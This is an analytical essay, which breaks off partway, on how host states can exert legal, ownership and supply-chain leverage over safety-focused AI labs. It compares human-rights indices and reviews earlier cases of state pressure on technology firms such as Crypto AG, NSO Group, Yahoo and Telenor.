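# Safety-focused AI labs in states with poor human-rights records: risks to governance and reputation

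## How a state gets a hold on an AI lab, and how its human-rights record is measured

Safety-focused AI labs are developers and testing bodies that say preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence is a main reason they exist. The best known have their headquarters in the United States, but their staff, computers and shareholders are more widely spread. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, has an office in Tel Aviv, and investment funds owned by Gulf governments have bought shares in American developers. Human-rights organisations accuse several of the governments concerned of serious abuses, and those governments dispute many of the allegations.

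Suppose a lab promises to build AI that will not harm people, and forty of its researchers work in a state accused of grave abuses. The lab's managers would normally direct their work, but the host state can also influence it, as can some governments further away. A host state is one in which a lab is incorporated or keeps its headquarters, staff or computers. Governments can exert this influence through territory, the company's nationality, its people, its owners and its supplies.

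### Five holds

The most familiar way for a state to get a hold on a lab is through its territory, where it can send police to an office or obtain a court order for a server. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of who runs the world's data centres, explains that international law allows a state to exercise jurisdiction over conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there. How much this matters to a lab depends on what it keeps in the country. A sales office contains little worth taking, but a server may contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab.

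A state may also claim authority over its nationals abroad, including companies. If an American company operates a server in Frankfurt, both Germany and the United States can claim authority over the server. The operator's nationality is a jurisdictional hook, a fact on which a state can base its legal claim. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China have both passed laws requiring their companies to meet government requests for data wherever it is stored. Three American firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the cloud computing market, followed by Alibaba and Tencent of China, so a lab's choice of cloud provider can bring it under a foreign government's claim.

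The same principle applies to individuals. An engineer who emigrates usually keeps their original citizenship, and may also have army reserve duties, obligations from earlier secret work, or parents still living in their home country. A government can use any of these without contacting the company, which may never find out. This makes a state's hold through people the hardest kind to measure. It is also the easiest to exaggerate, because citizenship alone is not evidence that anyone has pressured an employee. Labs can't easily avoid the problem by hiring other people. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) points out in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that most of the world's AI talent is in a few places, and that many countries have to let in foreign experts despite the security risk.

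Shares usually come with votes, and sometimes with a board seat or a right to inspect confidential plans. A sovereign investor (a fund that a state owns or directs) may hold a small stake with none of these and still influence the lab. Developing advanced models requires repeated fundraising, and managers may hesitate to offend a backer whose money they expect to need next year. Such influence is difficult for outsiders to prove and about as difficult for the lab to disprove.

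The remaining way for a state to get a hold on a lab is through the supplies and income the lab depends on. Frazier treats a nation's dependence on another country for data, computing power, talent or energy as a strategic weakness. A lab has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its chips may need an export licence (a government's permission to sell or send controlled technology abroad), its data centre needs electricity, and a government contract may provide a good part of its income. The "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued shortly before leaving office, illustrates how far such control could reach. It gave 18 countries nearly unrestricted access to American chips, capped sales to most of the rest of the world, and in effect barred about 25 adversaries. The Trump administration dropped the rule within months, which shows how quickly a supplier's government can change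 the terms of access.

More than one state can have a hold on the same lab. For example, a lab could be incorporated in Delaware, employ researchers in Tel Aviv, rent servers in Abu Dhabi, have a Qatari fund among its shareholders and use American-designed chips throughout. The United States could then act through the lab's incorporation and its chips, Israel through its office and staff, the United Arab Emirates through the data centre, and Qatar through the fund's shares. An outsider could not tell from any one of these locations which state would prevail if they disagreed.

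### From a legal claim to actual control

Richardson and colleagues tried to count one kind of claim, which a state holds through the company that operates a data centre. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States, some running and others planned. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment, and for 56% of the investment in projects that sources described as having AI uses. Confirmed operators from the host country accounted for 11%. A government may therefore fund a data centre on its own territory for the sake of digital sovereignty and still have an American company operating it.

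The researchers extended the estimate to the whole world. Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, estimates that 54% of capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76. By this estimate, the United States has a possible legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, and about 80% of the capacity in AI data centres.

These figures are rough, as Richardson and colleagues say. They could identify no operator for 36% of the investment, information on Chinese projects is scarce, and their data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The sum also combines a share of capacity with a share of money. It seems safe to believe that American companies run a large part of the world's AI computing outside America, but not that the figure is exactly 76%.

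More important for a lab, the 76% consists of claims, and asserting jurisdiction over a data centre does not in itself give a government control of it. According to Richardson and colleagues, a government's ability to compel access to data, restrict the use of the machines or enforce its rules depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, a US court can fine the company at home but cannot send marshals into the building. The local police can enter, but if the company keeps the encryption keys in Seattle, they may seize machines whose contents they cannot read. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate such claims with the host country.

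Host governments can obstruct projects. About 12% of the 775 projects had reported setbacks such as delays and cancellations, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country was one of the two most common causes. The US government can also exert influence through chip exports, since every AI project for which the researchers could find the information used American-designed processors. But an export licence works best before delivery, because a government that wants to influence how installed chips are used needs help from the operator or the host.

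### Co-option, complicity and loss of trust

Critics of a lab's location worry about co-option, complicity and loss of trust. A state co-opts a lab when it uses the lab's models, staff or reputation for its own ends, through orders, pressure, ownership or secret access. A company is complicit when it knowingly contributes to abuses that someone else commits. A lab can also lose the trust of recruits, customers or foreign governments, even if it has done nothing to deserve it.

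A state can co-opt a lab's work without the lab's knowledge. For example, an intelligence service might persuade one engineer to copy a model's weights, then use the model to plan its own supply convoys. If nobody else found out, the lab would not be complicit and would lose no customers over it.

A company can contribute to abuse without being ordered or pressed to do anything. For example, it might sell model access on ordinary commercial terms to a police force that jails dissidents, knowing how the force will use it. A lab can also lose trust without coming under state pressure or contributing to abuse. If its foreign office only publishes research on model safety and the host government never contacts it, good candidates may still turn down jobs because of where the office is.

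The distinction matters because a remedy for one harm may do nothing about another. Strict limits on who can copy the weights help against the spy in the first case, but they would not have stopped the sale to the police, which falls under the company's human-rights duties. The evidence also differs, since the absence of any scandal at a lab is some evidence about its reputation but little evidence about whether anyone has copied its weights.

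### What the country scores measure

A state's human-rights record gives some indication of how it might use a hold on an AI lab. People often cite scores from three organisations as a summary of that record, but the scores measure different things.

In *Freedom in the World 2026*, Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators. The maximum is 100 points, with 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The report measures the freedom that individuals have in practice, "rather than governments or government performance per se", so armed groups as well as the government can lower a country's score.

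The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden publishes a Liberal Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1. The index combines free expression, free association, the quality of elections, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) scores the United States at 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.79 in 2023, and ranks it 51st of 179 countries. The steepest fall was in the legislature's ability to restrain the executive, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Freedom House lowered its US score by only 3 points out of 100 over the same year, for partly similar reasons that included executive dominance and a weak Congress. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two measures are built, since V-Dem treats checks on the executive as a large separate component and Freedom House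 spreads its points over 25 questions.

The World Justice Project, an advocacy group in the United States, measures the rule of law as people perceive and experience it. It uses more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 surveys of practitioners and experts to assess eight factors, according to The Straits Times in *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026). Some factors concern liberty, such as fundamental rights and constraints on government powers, while others concern whether the state functions, such as order and security or the enforcement of regulations.

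The table lists Freedom House scores, from *Countries and Territories*, and rule-of-law ranks. The ranks are for 2026 and come from The Indian Express's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026), except the Emirati rank, which is for 2025 and comes from Gulf Today's *UAE tops MENA region* (2025). The World Justice Project (2025) did not include Israel or Saudi Arabia in its list of Middle Eastern and North African countries, and it first included Qatar that year.

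| State | Freedom House 2026, total of 100 | Political rights, of 40 | Civil liberties, of 60 | Rule-of-law rank, of 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81, Free | 32 | 49 | 30th (2026) |
| Israel | 73, Free | 34 | 39 | not in the 2025 index |
| Qatar | 25, Not Free | 7 | 18 | added in 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18, Not Free | 5 | 13 | 37th (2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | 9, Not Free | 1 | 8 | not in the 2025 index |
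| China | 9, Not Free | −2 | 11 | 92nd (2026) |

China's political-rights score can fall below zero because Freedom House subtracts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a country or territory.

How the United Arab Emirates compares with the United States depends heavily on the index. The World Justice Project (2025) ranked the United States 27th for the rule of law and the Emirates 37th, but the two countries are 63 points apart on the Freedom House scale. Freedom House's country page, *United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives the country 0 out of 4 for an independent judiciary. These numbers could reflect both the experience of a company in a commercial dispute and that of a dissident on trial. For a lab that fears a government order, the judiciary score is the most relevant of them.

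### Conduct abroad, and power over companies

Israel's score of 73 excludes the West Bank and the Gaza Strip, which Freedom House scores separately at 22 and 2. Freedom House describes Israel's institutions as generally guaranteeing political rights and civil liberties to the population "within its borders", but also reports long-term discrimination against Arab and other minorities there. China's score of 9 likewise excludes Tibet, which scores 0, and Hong Kong, which scores 41. Freedom House says it scores some territories separately because conditions there differ significantly from those in the related country and their boundaries are stable enough for yearly comparison (*Freedom in the World 2025*, 2025).

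That is a sensible way to describe how free people are in each place, and Freedom House publishes all the figures side by side. But quoting the 73 alone as a verdict on the Israeli government's conduct is misleading. The territorial scores don't measure that conduct either, because they describe the conditions people live under without dividing the blame among the authorities and armed groups responsible. A government's conduct further abroad is even harder to see in the scores. If it arms a militia in another country, the freedom people lose there lowers that country's score, but the supplier's own score may not change.

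The scores also measure little of a government's power over companies. Of the 25 questions on the Freedom House page for the Emirates, the closest is whether individuals can own property and set up private businesses without undue interference from the state or anyone else. The Emirates score 1 out of 4 on it. No question covers whether a ministry can demand a copy of a model's weights, direct a firm's engineers or stop it from moving abroad. V-Dem's measures of how far courts and legislatures restrain the executive are probably the nearest substitute, but they cover executive power in general, and even where courts are strong, a statute may let the government give a company orders. The United States has the highest Freedom House score of the six states in the table, but it also has, by Richardson and colleagues' estimate, a possible legal claim to about three-quarters of the world's computing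 capacity.

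## Three views on where a safety-focused lab may operate

A lab that worries about state control could stay out of states with poor human-rights records, operate there under strict conditions, or decide that every powerful government is a threat, including its own. All three views have defenders, but few defenders have written out a complete argument. To test the views, readers have to piece together the premises from essays, company announcements, interviews and, in one case, a comment on an internet forum.

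### Staying out

People who think a lab should avoid states with poor records argue roughly as follows:

- A government that faces few legal limits can make demands that a company has no safe way to refuse.
- Advanced AI is unusually valuable to governments, so such demands are likely.
- A respected lab makes the state around it look more respectable, even if the government never demands anything.
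- A safety-focused lab should therefore keep its staff, computers and shares out of such states.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, supplied much of the reasoning for this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that democracies should be the ones to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", both to keep authoritarian governments from overpowering them and to prevent human-rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes the passage.

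The essay's definition of "powerful AI" helps to explain why a government would want it. Amodei means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and engineering. He repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay from January 2026. There he describes China's government as an autocracy that runs a high-tech surveillance state and writes, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

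Amodei's argument is about which countries should lead in AI. It supports a rule about offices only if someone can show that an office, a server or a shareholding would give an authoritarian government a say in how powerful AI develops.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, apply similar reasoning to data centres. They argue that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, so democracies should pool their territory, electricity, capital and supply chains. One of their findings suggests that staying out of autocracies may cost less than it seems. Computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost of a data centre and sells at similar prices worldwide, so cheap local land and labour reduce the total very little. A lab that turns down a site in an autocracy may still lose a rich investor or a quick connection to the power grid.

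Israel is a harder case for this view. Sutskever, Gross and Levy (2024) announced their new lab in *Safe Superintelligence Inc* on 19 June 2024, describing it as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had left it a month earlier. A commenter on a public technology forum objected to the choice of Tel Aviv, citing press reports that the Israeli military was using AI to identify targets for air strikes in Gaza. The commenter also criticised the government's treatment of the supreme court and of journalists, and predicted that it would co-opt the lab's work. They accused Israel of war crimes and genocide, and said that a lab's concern for humanity was unconvincing if it had an office there.

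The published case against that office is thin. The forum comment was a few paragraphs long, and most of the replies around it were jokes and insults. The commenter did not explain what Israeli law would let the government demand, or what the lab would keep in Tel Aviv that the government might want. On LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI, readers of the announcement asked who was funding the company, how it would measure whether safety was "ahead", and whether they could trust Sutskever to run it, but they did not object to Tel Aviv.

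Critics have made a much fuller case against larger companies. Francesca Albanese, the United Nations' independent expert on Palestine, named dozens of firms, including Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a report alleging corporate complicity and direct participation in Israeli crimes against Palestinians, according to the news site Common Dreams. The lack of a similar report on Safe Superintelligence is only weak evidence that its office is safe, since outsiders have little to investigate at a young lab with no product.

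Amodei's reasoning and the forum commenter's also lead to different conclusions about Tel Aviv. Freedom House rates Israel as Free, so a rule that separated democracies from autocracies would probably allow the office. The commenter was mostly concerned with the war in Gaza, which Israel's own score doesn't cover. Anyone who wants labs to avoid states with bad records therefore has to decide whether to judge a government by its treatment of its own population, its conduct abroad, or both.

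The weakest premise here is that a lab's presence makes the state more respectable. It gets some support from Globes' *Safe Superintelligence seeks Tel Aviv talent*, in which the Israeli investor Dovi Frances said that nobody could take Sutskever's choice for granted, given the global criticism of Israel, and called it an important statement. But Frances was speaking about the standing of Israel's technology industry, so his remark is weak evidence that an office changes how foreign governments or voters judge the Israeli state. Opponents of such offices can drop this premise and still argue from the danger of coercion, but they then need evidence that host governments make the demands they fear.

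### Going, with safeguards

Defenders of offices and investors in contested states would put their case like this:

- A few places have most of the talent and capital, and a lab that avoids them will fall behind.
- Researchers are not answerable for what their government does.
- If careful labs stay away, less careful firms will hire the same people and take the same money.
- A lab can contain the remaining danger through its structure, for example by limiting investors' rights and keeping model weights elsewhere.
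- A safety-focused lab may therefore operate in a contested state if it has such safeguards.

Sutskever and his co-founders cited talent and their "deep roots" in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv as reasons for their choice. Globes reports that Sutskever and Daniel Gross both grew up in Israel, and Frances said that a visit with OpenAI in 2023 had shown Sutskever some of the local talent. The same article says that Israel's technology industry is not at the forefront of AI, apart from the chip designer Nvidia's operations there. The talent argument is therefore more convincing about particular people the founders know, or could recruit through friends, than about Israel as a whole. Its strength also depends on how many of those people would refuse to move to California.

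Amodei has moved towards this view on capital. Kurko reports that in a 2025 memo he proposed taking Gulf investment on "purely financial" terms.

The argument that a less careful firm would step in depends on how good the substitute is. If a security ministry could soon buy an equally capable model from another company, one lab's refusal would change little beyond keeping that lab uninvolved. But if the lab's model is clearly the best available, selling it would give the ministry something no other firm could provide. A company founded to build superintelligence before anyone else can hardly claim that its work would make no difference to a government that obtained it.

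Another difficulty with this argument is that every firm can claim a worse competitor would take its place. If they all act on that belief, the state gets the most accommodating terms any of them offers. The argument is more persuasive when a lab can name the competitor it expects to displace and say what it would do differently.

The weakest premise is that a lab can contain the danger through its structure. Sutskever and colleagues say their business model insulates safety and security from short-term commercial pressures. That may help against investors who want a product quickly, but it doesn't protect the lab from police with a court order. One LessWrong reader wanted the company to go further by promising not to publish its capability advances and by protecting its discoveries well enough to withstand theft by other states.

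A lab could reduce the danger with structural measures, such as keeping its weights in California and letting staff in Tel Aviv run experiments on them remotely, without permission to download anything. A government that raided the Tel Aviv office would then find no copy of the model, but it could still question researchers about how the lab trained it. That knowledge may be nearly as useful to a rival programme as the weights.

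A lab could also spread its code, data and staff over branches in several countries, so that it would survive if a government seized one of them. But each branch would need enough of the lab's work to carry on alone, which would make each one worth stealing from and leave the lab with more buildings to guard. A lab that mainly fears theft should probably concentrate its most sensitive work in one or two places.

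### The objection from collective blame

The case for going includes the moral premise that researchers are not answerable for their government, which is also an objection to staying out. People are responsible for what they do and for what they knowingly help others do, and living in a country or holding its passport doesn't by itself amount to either. If a lab refuses to employ people in Tel Aviv because of what the Israeli government does, it penalizes them for other people's decisions, which some of them may have voted and marched against.

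Israeli AI researchers described something like this in VentureBeat's *AI community fractured over Israel Hamas war* (2023), although they were talking about their colleagues' reactions to the war, not where labs open offices. One said that he and many others, especially in academia and on the left, felt betrayed and alone. Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University said that Israeli members of the "critical AI community", who study AI's social harms, also felt very alone. He added that this community, in Israel as elsewhere, was more progressive than others. If he is right, a boycott of Israeli researchers in that field would disproportionately affect people who are likely to disagree with their government.

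The collective-blame objection has less force against the argument from coercion. A lab can avoid a country because its government might threaten the staff, even if the lab believes all of them are honest, just as a bank can keep little cash at a branch in a town with many robberies without accusing the cashiers of theft. The respectability argument comes closer to collective blame, because it implies that association with the country is wrong in itself, whatever the people in the office do.

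If a lab that refuses to operate in a state would hire an engineer from that state in Palo Alto, its rule is about the territory and the state's powers there. The rule still disadvantages people who can't or won't emigrate, but not because the lab considers them guilty.

A government can pressure its citizens even when they live abroad, so a lab that applied the coercion argument consistently would turn away emigrants too, and would end up screening applicants by nationality. To avoid this, it needs a narrower rule based on what a job gives someone access to and on evidence of actual pressure. Strict controls on who can copy the weights, applied to every employee regardless of nationality, would address much of the concern.

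### Distrusting every capable host

Some writers doubt that the important line runs between states with good and bad records. Put together, their work suggests this argument:

- Any government that can use advanced AI for its security will want control over the labs that build it.
- Governments with good records have the means to get that control too, and the United States has more of them than most.
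- Human-rights scores do not measure how much a government wants a lab's technology, or what it can do to obtain it.
- Ranking host states by their rights records therefore misleads a lab about the danger it faces.

Much of the support comes from the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), which argues that the important questions are who has custody of a model, who has access to it and who decides on its release, and that a government can gain a say in all three without owning the company. Some writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalization" for the gradual process in which a government adds rules, contracts and conditions until a company that is still private makes few important decisions alone.

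The essay lists events that might push each government further. Washington might act if a model crossed a widely recognised danger threshold, if officials learned too late about a major advance, if the military came to depend on AI, or after a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Beijing might act if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, in a war or an acute crisis, if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if the Chinese government lost control over computing capacity. The lists overlap considerably, and nearly every item concerns the strategic importance of AI or a government's fear of losing control of it. If the lists are right, a lab becomes a target mostly because of how good its models are.

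The Cairo Review argues that the more the leaders of safety-focused labs describe AI as decisive for civilisation and comparable to weapons, the stronger the case they make for state authority over it. The essay criticises Amodei in particular for arguing both that AI needs strong safety governance and that America must stay ahead of China. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American labs belong to a national-security project, and both governments would then have more reason to draw their labs closer. On this account, a policy of keeping AI in democratic hands could encourage the state control that safety-focused labs want to avoid.

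The clearest example in this argument is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then announced that he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from specified government systems and contracts. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay written the following week, Leicht says the episode made observers doubt whether the American government in its current form should lead the world through the next years of AI. He concludes that a large minority of American labs' computers and business should move to allied democracies.

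Amodei has also qualified his confidence in democracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he asks them in his 2026 essay to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Axios reports that he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. So he doesn't think a lab is safe just because it is in a democracy, though he still wants democracies to have the upper hand.

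The premise about the scores is the weakest, because some of what they measure, such as independent courts and a free press, affects what happens after a lab says no. Without that premise, the argument shows that every capable host is dangerous, but not that they are all equally dangerous. Leicht doesn't accept the conclusion either. He calls the American project the best realistic bet, and the places where he wants labs to expand are liberal democracies, which he values for their stable institutions and predictable regulation.

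The Cairo Review says that China can compel cooperation more easily than the United States can and is closer to steering its labs in practice. It does not discuss rights records. Anthropic publicly refused its government and could expect a court to hear its complaint. A company without an independent court would have much less reason to refuse publicly.

Soft nationalization is also a loose term. Governments inspect aircraft makers, license drug companies and demand reports from banks, and few people would say the state has co-opted them. If a duty to report safety tests counts as a step towards co-option, then so does all industry regulation, and comparing that duty with a secret demand for model weights becomes meaningless.

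A more modest version of the argument holds despite these objections. Overall scores are a poor guide for a lab. It would do better to look at the specific limits on a government's power over companies and how durable they are, because it may stay in a country for decades. The US score on V-Dem's index fell steeply in two years, which is less time than many large data centres take to plan and build.

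### Five questions that divide the views

1. Do host states co-opt firms, and does a state's rights record predict which ones will? People who would stay out need the answer to both parts to be yes. Those who distrust every capable host expect a yes and then a no. The history of known cases needs careful reading, because secret co-option usually comes to light where journalists, courts and whistleblowers are free to expose it. A simple count of scandals could therefore make open societies look worse than closed ones.

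2. Can money or data centres give a state enough influence if the headquarters is elsewhere? Leicht wants allied democracies to host American labs' data centres partly because a host that can shut the machines down gains bargaining power. He suggests that a government able to switch off 10% of the world's capacity for running AI models could raise prices everywhere, and compares this to the influence that oil exporters get from single-digit shares of world supply. But this mechanism doesn't depend on the host being a democracy. If it works for France, it works for the United Arab Emirates.

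3. Does a contested location impose a real cost in reputation? The thin reaction to Safe Superintelligence's announcement suggests that the cost was small in June 2024, at least among the people who commented online. Candidates who decline to apply seldom announce it, however, so better evidence would come from recruitment, lost customers and the decisions of foreign governments. Leaving a country can cost a lab goodwill too, particularly among colleagues who see the departure as collective blame.

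4. Can a company's structure resist a state? The case for going depends heavily on this. A board can refuse an investor's request by pointing to the terms of the shares, but those terms are no answer to a court order, a cancelled export licence or a threat to an engineer's relatives. Safeguards therefore need testing against each kind of pressure separately, and against the lab's home government as well as its foreign hosts.

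5. Can a lab leave? If it can, a bad choice of host is a mistake that managers can correct, and the possibility of departure gives them something to bargain with. A lab could close an office of forty people within months, at some cost to the staff. Leicht argues that Anthropic could not move to Europe in the near future, because it depends on American computing capacity and capital markets. A lab in that position can't use the threat of leaving as a safeguard, and advice to avoid dangerous hosts comes too late for it.

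## What happened to earlier firms with dual-use technology

Governments pressured technology companies long before safety-focused AI labs existed. Six earlier cases show how states used their leverage over companies and what happened when one tried to leave. They involve a maker of cipher machines, a spyware developer, two American internet companies, a Norwegian phone operator and a Russian search engine. Most of these firms sold dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as military, intelligence or police ones. The account of each case covers what the state wanted, what leverage it used, whether the company knew or agreed, how the affair ended and what harm resulted.

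### Crypto AG's secret owners

For decades after the Second World War, the Swiss company Crypto AG was a leading supplier of encryption machines to governments. It had customers in about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). These governments did not know who owned the company. DW reports that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 to operate it together. Crypto Museum, an online museum that helped journalists investigate the affair, says that each agency held half the shares from 12 June 1970 and that the CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

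Crypto's owners wanted to read other countries' messages, so they rigged its machines to produce codes that their own codebreakers could easily break. A foreign ministry could check that its machine encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, but it would have needed expert codebreakers to notice that the cipher was weaker than it should have been. According to the CIA's classified history of the operation, Crypto's machines supplied roughly 40% of all the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s. The history is hardly a neutral source on the operation's results, since it also calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald.

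Some of the company's executives knew about the scheme, because the CIA relied on them to carry it out, but Hans Bühler, a salesman, apparently did not. Iran arrested him on a sales trip in 1992 and held him for nine months on espionage charges, according to Coffee or Die, an American magazine about the military. After his release he claimed that the machines contained a back door, as Iran seems to have rightly suspected, and the company fired him.

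Switzerland, the host state, did not own the company, but its intelligence service benefited. According to SecurityWeek, a Swiss parliamentary committee found that the service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto, while the government learned of it only in late 2019. The committee still held the government partly responsible, because the company had exported "vulnerable" machines from Switzerland for years. In its report (Swiss Parliament, 2021), the committee also criticised the service for playing down the affair instead of clarifying the legal position. However, one committee member, Philippe Bauer, told reporters that the eavesdropping had been a service to the country, according to Swissinfo, which mentions a hostage crisis in Libya as an example.

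Crypto's owners lost little, because the CIA sold the company in 2018, two years before journalists exposed the operation. The customers were harmed most, since they had bought machines that gave their secrets away. They could not have seen the risk from Switzerland's rights record, only from knowing who owned the company. Swiss neutrality probably made the machines easier to sell.

### NSO Group and the power to refuse a licence

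The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that gives its operator access to a phone's calls, files, messages, microphone and camera. Jacobs's *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* says the company licenses such tools to governments around the world, including some that can't develop their own. Israel classifies the spyware as a weapon, so its Ministry of Defense must approve every export, according to *Israel*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP. Buyers have included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico, Hungary and India.

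The Israeli government can use the licence as leverage in its dealings with other countries. The New York Times reported that Israel blocked sales of Pegasus to Estonia and Ukraine because it feared damaging its relations with Russia. Estonia had already made a $30 million down payment when a Russian official raised the matter with Israeli security agencies. The newspaper also reported that Israeli leaders approved sales to win diplomatic support abroad.

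NSO knew about this control because it had to apply for the licences. The government could make Pegasus sales serve its foreign policy by choosing which ones to allow, without infiltrating the company or giving its engineers orders. Many states license arms exports, and refusing a licence can prevent abuse as well as serve diplomacy. But a ministry may approve a buyer for reasons unrelated to how that buyer will treat journalists.

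In November 2021 the United States added NSO to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the companies on it. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that officials would refuse licences for such sales by default. This let the American government put pressure on NSO through its supplies, even though the company was based in Israel and the government owned no shares in it.

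WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, also sued NSO. Meta accused NSO of using the service to attack more than 1,400 people in 20 countries in 2019. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to Engadget's *Meta wins more than $167 million in damages from spyware maker*. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive. She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, ten times the compensatory award.

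The ban worried NSO more than the money. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO told the judge that losing access to WhatsApp could "force NSO out of business". It appealed, and the appeal was still pending in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) joined ten other organisations in a brief supporting the ban.

WhatsApp then had trouble enforcing its victory. It asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 new accounts whose behaviour matched earlier NSO testing, according to one of Meta's investigators, but she refused in October 2026. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge considered WhatsApp's evidence too thin because the company had withheld details of how it found the accounts, fearing they would help spyware companies avoid detection. Victims have had even less success.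 On 30 September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. Their lawyers intend to appeal.

American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO in late 2025. Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reported that the deal was worth several tens of millions of dollars and needed approval from the Israeli defence ministry's export agency. An NSO spokesperson said that the headquarters would stay in Israel under the ministry's full supervision, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

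David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became chairman of NSO and described it as "a far more careful company" than it had been five or six years earlier. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a research group that examines phones for spyware, gives reason to doubt this. It found with high confidence that someone had used NSO's Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement.

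Friedman's plan to sell to American police forces depends on getting NSO off the Entity List. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, calculates that NSO spent at least $7.6 million lobbying against the restrictions between 2020 and 2024. That is more than it owes WhatsApp under the judgment, which suggests that losing access to American suppliers and customers hurt the company more than the damages did.

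### Yahoo, Telenor and orders for users' records

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese province of Hunan, used a Yahoo email account to send notes to a website abroad. His notes described a Communist Party instruction on how the press should handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. State security officers asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for information about the account, and Yahoo supplied it. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

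China had leverage over Yahoo because the company had staff and a business there, which Yahoo said had to obey lawful Chinese orders. It was harder to establish whether Yahoo knew what it was contributing to. Its general counsel told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had not known the nature of the investigation, but a human-rights group later published the order, which referred to the illegal provision of state secrets. In China, that charge can cover political reporting. In 2007, Yahoo settled a lawsuit with the families of Shi and another jailed dissident, and its chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother at a congressional hearing. Shi left prison in 2013.

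Telenor, a phone company 54% owned by the Norwegian state, faced a more violent government. It had operated in Myanmar since 2014 and had 18 million subscribers there, according to Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor telecom faces lawsuit for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026). After seizing power in February 2021, the army demanded that Telenor follow its orders to conduct surveillance and block content. It pressed the company to activate interception equipment, the Thai news site MGR Online reported, citing Reuters. It also asked for records the company already held.

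Telenor decided to sell the business but kept handing over records in the meantime. Lawyers for its former customers say the army received data on at least 1,253 phone numbers, including call logs, locations, names and addresses. One of these customers was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and politician whom the junta later executed. His widow says the authorities arrested him right after obtaining his account information. Another customer, the activist Aung Thu, told Reuters that Telenor's data was the basis for a second arrest and came up at his interrogation and trial. These are the claimants' accounts, and no court has ruled on them.

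Telenor appears to have understood the danger. Dagens PS's *Telenor-skandalen* reports that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK obtained documents, including the company's own analyses, which suggested that 500 customers might be arrested if Telenor released their data. The claimants' lawyer, Jan Magne Langseth, says he has evidence that head office expressly recommended handing over data in some cases. If he is right, Telenor can't attribute the decisions only to frightened local managers.

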